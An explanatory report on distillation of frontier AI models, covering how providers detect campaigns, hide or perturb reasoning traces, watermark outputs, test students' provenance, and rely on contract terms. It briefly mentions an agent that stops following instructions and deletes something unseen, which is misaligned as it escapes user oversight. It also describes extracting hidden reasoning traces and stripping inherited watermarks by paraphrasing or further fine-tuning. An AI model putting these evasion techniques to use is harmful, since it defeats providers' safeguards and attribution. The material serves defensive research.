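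Benchmark results don't settle how much rivals train on closed-model output. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank that wants to preserve America's lead, examined them in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026). It used an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. The best American model led the best Chinese one by roughly 26 points in September 2023 and by only 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared. By November 2025 the lead had grown again to about 9 points. More recently, Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 158.

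The gap grew during 2025, when the agencies say all six companies were distilling. If distillation were the main cause of the earlier narrowing, the gap should have kept shrinking. However, the gap also depends on how fast American companies improve, so a Chinese model could have gained a great deal from distillation and still fallen further behind. SCSP itself warns that convergence doesn't establish what caused it, and that benchmarks can't separate a company's own progress from its gains from distillation.

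A developer could measure the effect of a closed model's output by fine-tuning two copies of the same pretrained model, one with that output and one without it, and publishing the difference. The accused companies may well have run such tests privately to decide whether the data were worth collecting. Anthropic could also run one by training an open-weight Qwen model on the kinds of exchanges it says Alibaba collected and measuring how much closer the model comes to Claude.

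## How do providers detect and hinder distillation?

Providers search their traffic for unauthorized distillation and close the accounts responsible. They also change their models' outputs so that a student model learns less from them. Both defenses affect customers who aren't distilling anything.

### Why a single account looks innocent

Providers can't recognize a distiller from a single request, because other customers ask for the same things. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mathematical proof, which a researcher may want for a paper and a distiller may want as training data.

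Monitoring individual accounts doesn't help much either, because distillers spread their requests across many. Anthropic's September figures allow a rough estimate of requests per account. Xiaomi sent about 400,000 requests in 20 days through some 1,500 accounts, or about 13 per account per day. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 in ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day if it used them all. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, the average account sent about 850 a day. A person would type far fewer, but a program that writes code can send hundreds of requests in a working day.

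### What gives a campaign away

Providers can detect distillation by comparing accounts. In February, Anthropic reported signs such as repetition, narrow focus and shared payments, and the American agencies' September advisory adds several more. According to SecureWorld, the agencies want providers to compare each account's usage with its subscription and to look for groups of accounts that behave alike at the same times. They also suggest flagging new accounts that reach their usage limit immediately rather than gradually.

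Providers automate part of this work with classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a request is to belong to a distillation campaign. Anthropic's classifiers look, among other things, for prompts that try to make Claude write out its reasoning. When the company is confident that a set of requests belongs to a campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts that sent them. According to the online essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, Anthropic also uses a milder measure for its Fable 5 model. It sends any request that the distillation classifier flags to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user about the switch.

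Banning accounts one by one achieves little. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and such resellers replace each account they lose. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic soon moved to another pool. Anthropic therefore tries to link accounts to each other and to an organization, then act against all of them together. OpenAI also bans whole networks. The Chinese news article *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* ("Mass bans are here! OpenAI goes to war on distillation"; 新智元, 2026) gives OpenAI's own count of thousands to tens of thousands of accounts banned a week, which doesn't show how much distillation remains.

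Distillers use several providers and cloud platforms, so each company sees only part of a campaign. To help others recognize the same actor, Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. The agencies want more companies to do this, but SecureWorld points out that competing AI companies have no established way to share such data and that the agencies didn't say who would organize the sharing. The companies may also worry about antitrust law.

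Identity checks are another defense. If Anthropic sees signs that someone is reselling Claude, or using it from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran, it can require the account holder to verify their identity. It bans those who fail. It has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, because fraudsters exploited those routes most often.

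### Most alarms can be false

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, and 5,000 of them are distilling its model. Its detector catches 95% of those 5,000 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Distilling | Not distilling |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,750 | 9,995 |
| Not flagged | 250 | 9,985,005 |

About two-thirds of the flagged accounts are innocent, even though the detector wrongly flags only one innocent account in a thousand. Innocent accounts outnumber distillers by about 2,000 to one, so false alarms outnumber correct ones even at that low error rate. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would cut off about 10,000 legitimate customers to stop 4,750 distillers.

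The provider can improve these odds by checking only the accounts where distillers are more common. Suppose 500,000 of the accounts are new, and 4,000 of the distillers are among them. The same detector, used only on new accounts, would correctly flag 3,800 distillers and wrongly flag about 500 other accounts, but it would miss the 1,000 distillers with older accounts. Anthropic applied one of its recent restrictions to new accounts first because it sees the highest concentration of distillation there.

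A second check, such as one on payment records, would also remove many false alarms if its mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, but often they will be related. For example, a university department that pays for its staff's accounts with one card and runs the same benchmark on all of them could trigger both checks.

False alarms mostly affect certain customers, such as large businesses and safety researchers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that large businesses' automated work produces some of the same signals as distillation, so volume alone proves little. Safety researchers may send thousands of similar prompts on one narrow subject to measure how often a model refuses harmful requests.

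In November 2026, an anonymous poster on the forum Hacker News wrote that Anthropic had accused their company of distilling Claude and had given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The poster said the company trained no models and suspected its automated tests had triggered the accusation. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) ("Distillation accusation against an API customer") stresses that the poster offered no evidence and that Anthropic hadn't commented publicly two days later. The story may be untrue, but it describes the kind of mistake to expect from the arithmetic. Few companies could prove within a day that they aren't training a model.

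Identity checks can also shut out paying customers. In October, holders of Russian passports, including a subscriber in New Zealand, reported that Anthropic had suspended their accounts after identity checks, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic hasn't confirmed that nationality was the reason, and the reports don't connect these users with distillation.

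When a provider suspects an account but isn't sure, the agencies recommend secretly giving it worse answers, with changes such as shallower reasoning or a different style. They advise against telling the account holder, because a distiller who knew about the change could work around it, but they want providers to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators. The provider first has to know who those people are, and SecureWorld warns that such judgments can go wrong in both directions. A wrongly suspected researcher could unknowingly publish measurements of a degraded model. Fable 5's open switch to Opus 4.8 avoids this problem because researchers can discard the affected answers, but it also lets distillers see which of their requests the classifier caught.

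### Withholding the reasoning

*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI tested whether showing customers only summaries of reasoning traces makes the output less useful for training. OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, giving some a teacher's exact traces and others only summaries. After fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning, the students with exact traces did better.

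Javaheri and colleagues found that this advantage can disappear. They trained small open models on math problems, first by distillation and then by reinforcement learning. With both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers, students that had only summaries and final answers to work from ended up about as good as students of the full traces. Their explanation is that distillation only has to get the student to solve harder problems occasionally, because reinforcement learning then makes it solve them reliably.

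The two results may not conflict. OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning and tested cybersecurity, while Javaheri and colleagues tested only math, with student models of at most 3 billion parameters. Summaries may protect some skills better than others, or may only delay a developer with the resources for more training. Javaheri and colleagues note that summaries also help stop models from revealing passwords and other sensitive information, and that distillers have to do extra work to use them.

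Withholding a closed model's reasoning traces doesn't stop distillers from having it grade or critique another model's reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, covers this practice in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

Providers must also stop distillers from extracting their models' hidden reasoning traces. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, first seen in early July, to extract protected reasoning from its models. OpenAI says the operators didn't break its encryption or gain direct access to stored conversations. In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described its defenses, including classifiers that check the text its models send to outside tools for hidden reasoning. In an internal test, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation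 succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. At the lower rate, a distiller would need about 500 attempts like those in the test to get each trace, though a million attempts would still yield about 2,000 traces.

### Preserved thinking

Anthropic has a related defense called preserved thinking. Claude's API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted blocks. The developer's software can't read them, but it sends them back with each new request so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. The API now checks that the instructions, tools and messages before each block are the same as when Claude produced it. If they have changed, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to let the API drop the block. Anthropic introduced the check because distillers commonly edit the earlier parts of a conversation to extract the reasoning.

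The check applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other recent models, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026. On some models, a reasoning block also works only for the account that created it or a linked account. This restriction makes it harder for distillers to move saved conversations to new accounts after a ban. It also protects any private information in the reasoning if someone leaks a conversation.

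Legitimate software also edits conversations, for example to shorten a long history, insert a reminder or change the available tools. Its developers may have to rewrite it to use Anthropic's features for these edits. Dropping the blocks is easier, but Claude may then use many more tokens, which customers pay for.

In October, Anthropic reported early evidence that its new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. A 90% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave about 15 million. A 99% cut would leave about 1.5 million, which would still match the size of DeepSeek's whole fine-tuning set for V3. Anthropic also can't count distillation it fails to recognize, so a campaign that got better at avoiding detection would look like a reduction.

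### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed showing customers the full reasoning trace, but choosing its tokens so that the trace makes poor training data. The provider doesn't know which student model a distiller will train, so it uses a small model as a stand-in.

Write θ for the proxy's weights and ℓ(θ) for its loss on a set of test problems, where a higher loss means worse performance. For each possible next token x, consider what would happen if the proxy took one small training step, of size η, to make x more probable. Its loss would change by

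Δ(x) = ℓ(θ + η ∇log p_θ(x | text so far)) − ℓ(θ)

If Δ(x) is positive, learning to write x makes the proxy worse at the problems. The teacher then picks its next token with probability proportional to

exp[ log p_T(x | text so far) / τ + λ · Δ(x) ]

The first part favors tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability, with τ as the temperature. The second favors tokens that harm the proxy. The provider sets the balance with λ.

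Calculating Δ directly would take a separate training step and a full set of test problems for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. For small steps, Δ(x) is proportional to the inner product of two gradients, ∇ℓ(θ) and ∇log p_θ(x). The same inner product measures how much more probable x becomes when the proxy's weights move in the direction that raises its loss. This gives a practical algorithm:

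1. Compute g = ∇ℓ(θ) once, and save a second copy of the proxy with weights θ + εg, where ε is very small. This copy is slightly worse at the problems.
2. At each position in the text, run both copies and compute Δ̂(x) = [log p_{θ+εg}(x) − log p_θ(x)] / ε for every token.
3. Add λ · Δ̂(x) to the teacher's log-probabilities, sample a token, add it to the text and repeat from step 2.

Tokens that the worse copy finds more probable than the original does become more likely to appear in the trace.

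Savani and colleagues tested this on math problems with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a Qwen proxy and a Llama student. At a setting where the teacher still got 70% of its answers right, the student ended up worse than if it had never been distilled. Raising the teacher's temperature, which makes its choices more random, had the same effect on the student but cut the teacher's accuracy to 20%. Since the method worked on a Llama student with a Qwen proxy, the two needn't come from the same model family.

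The published examples show how this changes the text. At 82% accuracy, a trace read like ordinary reasoning, followed by a stray reference to "Stingy Betty". At about 71%, the teacher responded to a question about the price of paintings by repeating the word "fiber" and writing that it could only help with XML-RPC requests (a type of message between computers), then solved the problem correctly. Customers wouldn't want to pay for such text, and a distiller could easily tell that something was wrong.

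Later methods are designed to make the changes less obvious. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of each trace, so that the rest stays coherent and the changes are harder to detect. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the trace after the teacher has finished it. Students trained on the rewritten traces scored about 10% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, close to random guessing. But a version that replaced only 30 tokens in each trace had little effect. The effect on customers remains a problem, and *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) is another attempt to keep the teacher's reasoning fluent.

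Javaheri and colleagues tested whether antidistillation sampling does lasting damage to student models. Their three settings reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original level. The students scored lower immediately after distillation. After reinforcement learning, however, students from the two milder settings performed almost as well as a student of the unaltered teacher, and better than a student that had received reinforcement learning without distillation. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm, but it also left the teacher of little use.

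Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss of accuracy would probably be too much for a commercial provider. They also say that all the earlier studies they know of tested students immediately after distillation, so the protection reported for other methods may also fade with further training. Their own test used only math problems and a very small student, with 0.5 billion parameters. They conclude that providers should focus on recognizing groups of related requests as they arrive. They judge from public reports that providers have so far mostly detected campaigns after the fact, although Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's while it was still running.

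### What outsiders can no longer see

When providers withhold a model's reasoning traces to hinder distillation, they also withhold evidence of how the model behaves. O'Shei argues that customers need the traces to supervise agents, because a trace is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. Without it, a customer may not notice until the agent deletes something. O'Shei acknowledges that traces aren't always reliable, but they can still be useful as warnings.

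Hiding reasoning traces also deprives independent researchers of evidence. DeepSeek lets anyone read R1's traces, so Zhou and colleagues could observe that R1 refuses only after finding a danger in its reasoning. Outsiders can't check this directly in a closed model that returns only summaries. In an online discussion, *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, participants used an older model's readable traces and omissions from Anthropic's reports on newer models to try to work out how Anthropic had trained Claude's reasoning.

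Savani and colleagues point out that the threat of distillation gives providers a reason to hide or summarize reasoning, so a method that made traces safe to publish could help researchers. Antidistillation sampling is poorly suited to this because it chooses some words for their effect on a student, which makes the trace a less faithful record of the model's reasoning. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a more suitable method, which rewrites traces to hinder training while keeping the information a human reader would want. Human judges were among those who checked that the information survived. But readers would still have to trust the provider's rewriting, and Javaheri and colleagues argue that a student can still learn from any text that keeps the information.

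The defenses could also discourage research that uses distillation openly. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* supports stopping companies that break into APIs, but objects to calling what they do a "distillation attack". Academics and businesses rely on ordinary distillation, and the author fears that people who know little about the technique will associate all distillation with abuse.

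## Can a finished model reveal its teacher?

A provider that misses a distillation campaign in progress can still look for evidence in the finished student. A provenance test examines a model for signs that its developer trained it on a particular teacher's outputs. The weakest test is to ask the model who made it. Comparing its style and answers with the teacher's gives better evidence. The best evidence comes from a mark the provider hid in the teacher's text before anyone collected it.

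### Models that call themselves Claude

DeepSeek's V3 called itself ChatGPT in five of eight attempts, according to Neowin's *DeepSeek-V3 has a problem*. In July 2026, Kimi K3 called itself Claude in four of ten runs without a system prompt, according to *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Both cases led to accusations of distillation.

Such mistakes are too common to prove much. Another LessWrong post, *Who do LLMs self identify as*, reports that about 60% of 190 models gave a wrong name at least once when asked short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages. Claude said in Chinese that it was Alibaba's Qwen and in Russian that it was DeepSeek-V3, so treating a wrong name as proof of distillation would mean concluding that Anthropic had distilled both.

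A simpler explanation for a model giving another assistant's name is that it learned the name from web text. The web is full of conversations in which an AI assistant says it is ChatGPT or Claude, and pretraining on them makes those names likely answers to "Who are you?" DeepSeek says the web pages used to pretrain V3 contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 could have learned to call itself ChatGPT this way. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. The 11 included models from Mistral and the American institute AllenAI.

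A model that keeps giving the same wrong name is more suspicious. The median model in the 190-model survey gave a wrong name in less than 1% of its answers, but some models did so often and nearly always gave the same one. An earlier survey, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, found that Kimi K2.5 gave a wrong name in 39% of its answers. In the 190-model survey, at least 95% of Kimi K2.5's wrong names were Claude.

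Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found a more specific clue in K3. When he wrote the beginning of its answer, K3 sometimes continued with dated version names such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which real Claude models never use for themselves. So K3 can't have learned these names just by imitating Claude's descriptions of itself. It may have seen them in records of API calls or in public code. Greenblatt said his results weren't definitive proof of distillation, according to 추 (2026), in *Called the 'Second DeepSeek Shock'… China's AI Hit by Identity Controversy*.

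A model giving its own name correctly is even weaker evidence about its teacher. Three days after the first test, K3 called itself Kimi in all ten runs, probably because Moonshot had changed something on its servers. A developer can also replace "Claude" with its own model's name throughout the training data.

An answer received through an API may also come from a different model. Anthropic says Moonshot presented Claude's answers to some customers as Kimi's, in which case "I'm Claude" would be true. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) describes how a relay can switch models partway through a conversation and forge the metadata. If the developer has published the weights, testers can avoid this problem by running the model themselves.

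### Similar style, similar answers

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), Lee and colleagues tried to measure distillation using such clues. They used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training, to see how easily each model would give a false identity. They also measured how closely its responses resembled those of other models. They concluded that most models were highly distilled, with exceptions including Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao.

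The conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Some of the jailbreaks used role-play or strong hints, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these may have caused some of the inconsistencies. They also found more distillation in base models than in models with later alignment training. If the measurement mainly captured fine-tuning on a rival's answers, base models should show less, so it may partly reflect AI-written text on the web.

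Models can resemble each other without distillation. *TokenPrint* (2026) lists shared starting weights, overlapping training data and similar competence as other possible causes. To interpret a similarity score, a tester needs to know how similar two models would be for those reasons alone.

A model's writing style can also point to a different teacher than the name it gives itself. In a test of honesty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its responses, K3 in 11%, and GPT-5.2 in none. K3 used em dashes in 95% of its responses and GPT-5.2 in 92%, while Sonnet used none. On these markers, K3 wrote more like GPT, though it sometimes called itself Claude. However, the researchers picked the markers by hand and describe the analysis as exploratory.

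Systematic methods do better than lists of verbal habits. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) showed that a classifier can recognize with high accuracy which model wrote a text, and that shuffling the words barely reduces its accuracy. Models trained on another model's text inherit many of these habits. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to use them to pick a student's teacher from a fixed list. Matching words and phrases proved unreliable. Comparing part-of-speech templates, which record only the type of each word in a sequence, worked better. "The final answer" and "a careful reader" both fit the template determiner, adjective, noun. The templates that students used most resembled their teachers'.

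Developers usually train a model further after distilling it, which could erase these habits. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, tested public models that had gone through such training. Their method also looks for recurring grammatical patterns and needs only the models' current text. It consistently identified the teacher, and the patterns lasted through preference optimization and reinforcement learning. The method can also return no match, which makes false accusations less likely.

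Some other tests have achieved perfect scores, but under favorable conditions. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) picked the right teacher from ten candidates for all seven models it examined, which were the models DeepSeek distilled from R1 and another model trained on R1's traces. Accuracy fell to zero when the test used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning traces. Outsiders would have the same trouble with a closed model that hides its reasoning, though its provider could still run the test. Jang and colleagues add that reference-based methods need a copy of the student from before distillation, which an outsider may not be able to get.

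A tester can also train "shadow" models, some distilled from the teacher and some independent, and compare a suspect with both groups. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained some shadow models on a teacher's reasoning traces and others only on reference answers. They then compared how well the suspect and each group predicted the teacher's traces. The test caught every distilled suspect at a false-positive rate of 2%, but it involved only one small teacher and one type of student.

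*Leave It to the Experts* (2025) detected distillation with 100% accuracy using only text from the teacher and the suspect. It trained a stand-in model for each and compared which internal components, called experts, the two stand-ins used. This takes more compute than comparing texts, and the result again came from a controlled comparison.

Methods that choose a teacher from a list of candidates can pick the wrong model if the real teacher isn't on the list. For example, a tester who left R1 off the list might attribute its students to whichever closed model R1 most resembles. *DistDNA* (2026), which presents a way to recognize models by their responses, warns that a false attribution can do legal and reputational harm, especially when the real teacher isn't among the candidates.

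Some tests check for related weights rather than distillation. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, and compared how often each answer came up. This identified a model's family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. Bruckner also found that a service sold as a company's own flagship model gave answers indistinguishable from those of an open-weight Qwen model. This gives reason to suspect that the service runs Qwen's weights, but such a test could miss a distilled student because distillation doesn't copy weights.

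### A watermark the student inherits

A provider can avoid much of this ambiguity by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern in the way its model chooses tokens. Other models are unlikely to share this pattern. In one common design, the software uses the preceding few tokens and a secret key to put 25% of the vocabulary on a marked list, then makes the marked tokens somewhat more probable. The list changes with the preceding tokens, so the text looks ordinary to a reader, but anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the marked tokens.

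Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a student trained on watermarked text picks up a weak version of the pattern. They called this effect radioactivity. The student learns that certain tokens are slightly more likely after certain others, and some of those preferences came from the watermark, though it doesn't learn the watermark's key.

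Suppose a tester has the student write 10,000 tokens. If it never learned from watermarked text, about 2,500 of them should be on the marked lists. If 2,700 are, the excess in standard deviations is

z = (2,700 − 2,500) / √(10,000 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 200 / 43.3 ≈ 4.6

Chance would produce a result this high about once in 500,000 tests. In a sample of only 1,000 tokens, the same 27% share of marked tokens would give z ≈ 1.5, a result at least that high occurring by chance about 7% of the time. Because the inherited pattern is weak, testers need a lot of text. Sander and colleagues scored 600,000 tokens when they had access only to the student's answers.

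The formula assumes that the tokens are independent, and repetition breaks this assumption. The same token after the same context is always marked or always unmarked, so counting it again adds no information. If the 10,000 tokens were 100 copies of one 100-token passage, they would give only 100 independent results, each counted 100 times. The standard deviation of the count would be 100 × √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 433 instead of 43, and z would be about 0.5, which is no evidence. Testers therefore count each combination of context and token only once.

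The test prompts can cause a similar error. Testers prompt the student with watermarked text from the teacher to bring out the pattern, and even an innocent model may repeat phrases from the prompt. Sander and colleagues measured the effect using the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if the student had not learned from watermarked text. Innocent models got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ until the researchers excluded contexts that appeared in the prompt. That would have looked like very strong evidence of distillation. After the correction, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for an innocent model.

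### How much marked text a test needs

Sander and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-1 on 100,000 instructions and answers written by Llama-2, and varied the share that was watermarked. With access to the student's weights, they could detect traces of the watermark with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when only 5% of the data was marked, even without knowing which of the teacher's outputs the student had seen. With only the student's text, they needed about 10%. When they knew which outputs the student had trained on, 1% was enough, even from text alone.

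Shares like these matter because a developer may train a model on text from several teachers, which dilutes each one's mark. But the unmarked data in these experiments came from the same teacher as the marked data, so the experiments don't show how text from other teachers would affect the result.

Further training weakened the signal without removing it. A second round of fine-tuning on human-written text raised the average p-value in one test from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. The signal was also much weaker when the watermark's marked list depended on four preceding tokens (p-value about 0.04) than when it depended on one (around 10⁻⁴⁴), because longer contexts rarely recur in the student's text.

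Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a test at Meta that doesn't need exact contexts to recur. It compares texts using a small "probe" model that has never trained on watermarked text:

1. Collect the student's answers and calculate the gradient that would make the probe more likely to write them.
2. Do the same for the teacher's answers, once under the real watermark key and once under each of 999 decoy keys.
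3. Remove the directions in which ordinary models' gradients also vary, since these mostly reflect the task and the language.
4. Rank the 1,000 keys by how closely their gradients align with the student's. The p-value is the fraction of keys that score at least as high as the real one.

If the student never learned from the marked text, the real key is no more likely to come first than any decoy. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1 in 1,000, and the test doesn't require tokens to be independent.

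For each watermark design, Chang and colleagues distilled 1,200 students from one teacher, using 24 starting models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the new test detected 79% of students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. Sander and colleagues' text-only test detected 29% and 1.3% in the same two cases. Most of the students the new test missed had also failed to learn the math they were being taught.

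The next table shows detection rates under different conditions, all with three-token contexts and a 1% false-positive rate. The groups of students differ somewhat between rows.

| Condition | Chang and colleagues' test | Sander and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Student tested on the kind of math it learned | 99% | 9% |
| Teacher's text sampled at a lower temperature (0.5) | 51% | 2% |
| Student tested on code instead of math | 4% | 2% |
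| Student's weights compressed to 8 bits | 99% | 7% |
| After reinforcement learning on math | 93% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on unmarked multilingual math | 4% | 5% |
| After fine-tuning on unmarked general reasoning | 1% | 3% |

The last two rows show the most serious weakness. A developer can hide the mark from a text-only test by fine-tuning the student on other data, which in these experiments also improved its math scores. The mark was still in the weights, and a test that used both the weights and the exact text the student had trained on identified at least 95% of these students. However, a real tester would rarely have that text.

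Paraphrasing the teacher's text before training can also defeat the test. Chang and colleagues found that it hid the watermark from their text-only test. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed inherited watermarks both by targeted paraphrasing and by counteracting them as the student model generated text.

Dilution weakened detection more than in the 2024 experiments. Chang and colleagues' test did no better than chance when at most 10% of the training text was marked, and its detection rate exceeded 90% only when 75% was marked. Their watermark was subtler, designed to leave the teacher's average token probabilities unchanged, and their students trained on just 1,900 worked solutions. A commercial developer might use far more marked text but also mix in far more unmarked text, so it's hard to say how well the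 test would work on a model like Kimi K3.

Other marks are designed to pass to students. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) adapts antidistillation sampling to choose tokens that leave a detectable trace in the student instead of tokens that harm it. Its method balanced text quality and detection better than marked lists did.

*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a fingerprint planted in a model's answers to one kind of question. A student trained on 1,000 of the teacher's answers, only 50 of them to math problems, showed the fingerprint in 57 of 100 math answers, well above the threshold of 22. The fingerprint never appeared in students trained on no math, or in answers to general instructions. A small amount of data on the right subject can therefore be enough to pass on the fingerprint, though all 1,000 answers came from the marked teacher.

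*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) covers the case where someone steals a watermarked model's weights and distills the model into a student of a different design. Its detector flagged 79% to 81% of the student's texts and about 1.4% of texts from students of an unwatermarked teacher. Here too, all the distillation data came from the watermarked model.

### What a positive result would prove

Chang and colleagues report that Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026. The release of Kimi K3 and the exchanges that Anthropic counted in its September report both came before then, so testing for this watermark can't settle those disputes, but it could help with later ones.

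A positive result would be good evidence that a later student had trained on Claude's text. It wouldn't show who collected the text or whether anyone broke a contract to get it. The developer might have used false accounts, bought transcripts from a reseller, or downloaded web pages where people posted Claude's answers. However, a strong result would make a few stray web pages an unlikely explanation, because current tests generally miss small amounts of marked text.

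The provider's records could narrow this down. Sander and colleagues' test is much more sensitive when the tester uses the exact outputs that the student trained on. Suppose Anthropic ran the test on text it had sent to one group of suspicious accounts, then on similar text sent to other customers. A much stronger result for the first group would connect those accounts to the student, but the student's developer might still have bought the text from whoever ran the accounts.

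A low p-value is also less conclusive if the provider has run many tests. A provider that tests 1,000 innocent models at a false-positive rate of 0.1% should expect one false alarm. Because it holds the secret key, it could also try many keys or subjects and publish only the best result. It could prevent this suspicion by depositing the key with a third party before the student's release and naming the subject to be tested in advance. *DistDNA* recommends that any serious accusation based on similar responses also be supported by documents or the models' weights, and that the accused be able to contest it.

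A negative result doesn't clear a developer, since the tester may have picked the wrong subject or later training may have hidden the teacher's traces. Developers who publish their weights are easier to check, because testers can run the actual model and use the more sensitive tests. If the student is closed, testers have to rely on its text and trust that the answers come from the model they asked for.

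## Do terms of service stop distillation?

Even if a provider can prove that a developer trained on its model's text, the provider still needs a legal claim. AI companies probably have no copyright in what their models write, so they rely mainly on their terms of service, the contract a customer accepts when opening an account. Anthropic had such a contract in place during the campaigns it reported, but the distillers collected their exchanges anyway.

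The contract could still matter if a court would enforce it. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) doubt that courts would enforce many of these terms, and think the bans on training competing models are especially weak. They write about American law, which is relevant because OpenAI and Anthropic both choose California law for business customers outside Europe.

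### What the contracts forbid

The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, with the business contract OpenAI published in May 2025 and other companies' terms. The Google, Microsoft and Llama 2 wording comes from a survey by Henderson and Lemley.

| Contract | Forbidden | Exceptions in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business customers | Using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products and services | Private classifiers and similar tools; fine-tuning OpenAI's own models |
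| Anthropic, business customers | Accessing Claude to build a competing product, including by training competing models | Anything Anthropic expressly approves |
| Google, Gemini API (2025) | Using the service to develop models that compete with it | None |
| Microsoft Copilot (2024) | Using the service or its data to create, train or improve any other AI service | None |
| xAI, Grok 2 weights (2025) | Training other general-purpose models on the weights or their output | Fine-tuning Grok 2 itself |
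| Meta, Llama 2 weights (2023) | Using the weights or their output to improve any other large language model | Llama 2 and models derived from it |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms don't define what counts as competing. A general chatbot competes with ChatGPT, but a model that answers questions about a shop's deliveries probably doesn't. A small open model that a university publishes for research is harder to classify, because anyone could turn it into a chatbot.

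OpenAI's exception for classifiers is narrow. A bank could use GPT's answers to train a program that sorts its own email, but it would lose the exception if it sold or published the program. Even then, the bank would breach the terms only if the program competed with something OpenAI sells.

OpenAI restricts what customers do with the output, while Anthropic restricts their reasons for using the service. A company might use a closed model for customer service and decide a year later to train a rival chatbot on the saved answers. That would clearly break OpenAI's rule if the model was OpenAI's, but if it was Claude, the company could argue that it hadn't accessed the service to build a rival.

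Anthropic also forbids customers from reselling Claude without approval or helping anyone else break these rules. An earlier version of the clause didn't mention resale, which has since become one of the main routes for distillers. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for individual users, also ban extracting output automatically.

Both companies say the customer owns the output. OpenAI transfers to the customer all its rights in the output, "if any", and the tracking site ConductAtlas recorded the same wording in August 2026 (*OpenAI Business Terms*). OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make an exception for ChatGPT's spoken output, which customers may use only noncommercially. Anthropic transfers its rights only if the customer obeys the contract, so a distiller may never receive them, though that would help Anthropic only if it has rights in the output.

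### Licenses that allow distillation

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license, which permits almost any use, and said people could distill R1 to train other models. Anyone who does so has no contract with OpenAI, even if R1 learned partly from OpenAI's text.

Meta moved in the same direction in July 2024, when it released Llama 3.1 and dropped its ban on using Llama to train other models. It instead required developers to put "Llama" at the start of a derivative model's name. DeepSeek named two of its students DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which include "Llama" but don't start with it. Alibaba, now accused of the largest distillation campaign against Claude, had a ban like Meta's in its first Qwen license in 2023 but later adopted permissive licenses for most Qwen models.

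Google's original terms for Gemma, its family of open-weight models, let developers train on Gemma's output. But the terms counted a student model made to perform like Gemma as a derivative of it, so Gemma's restrictions on harmful use applied to the student too.

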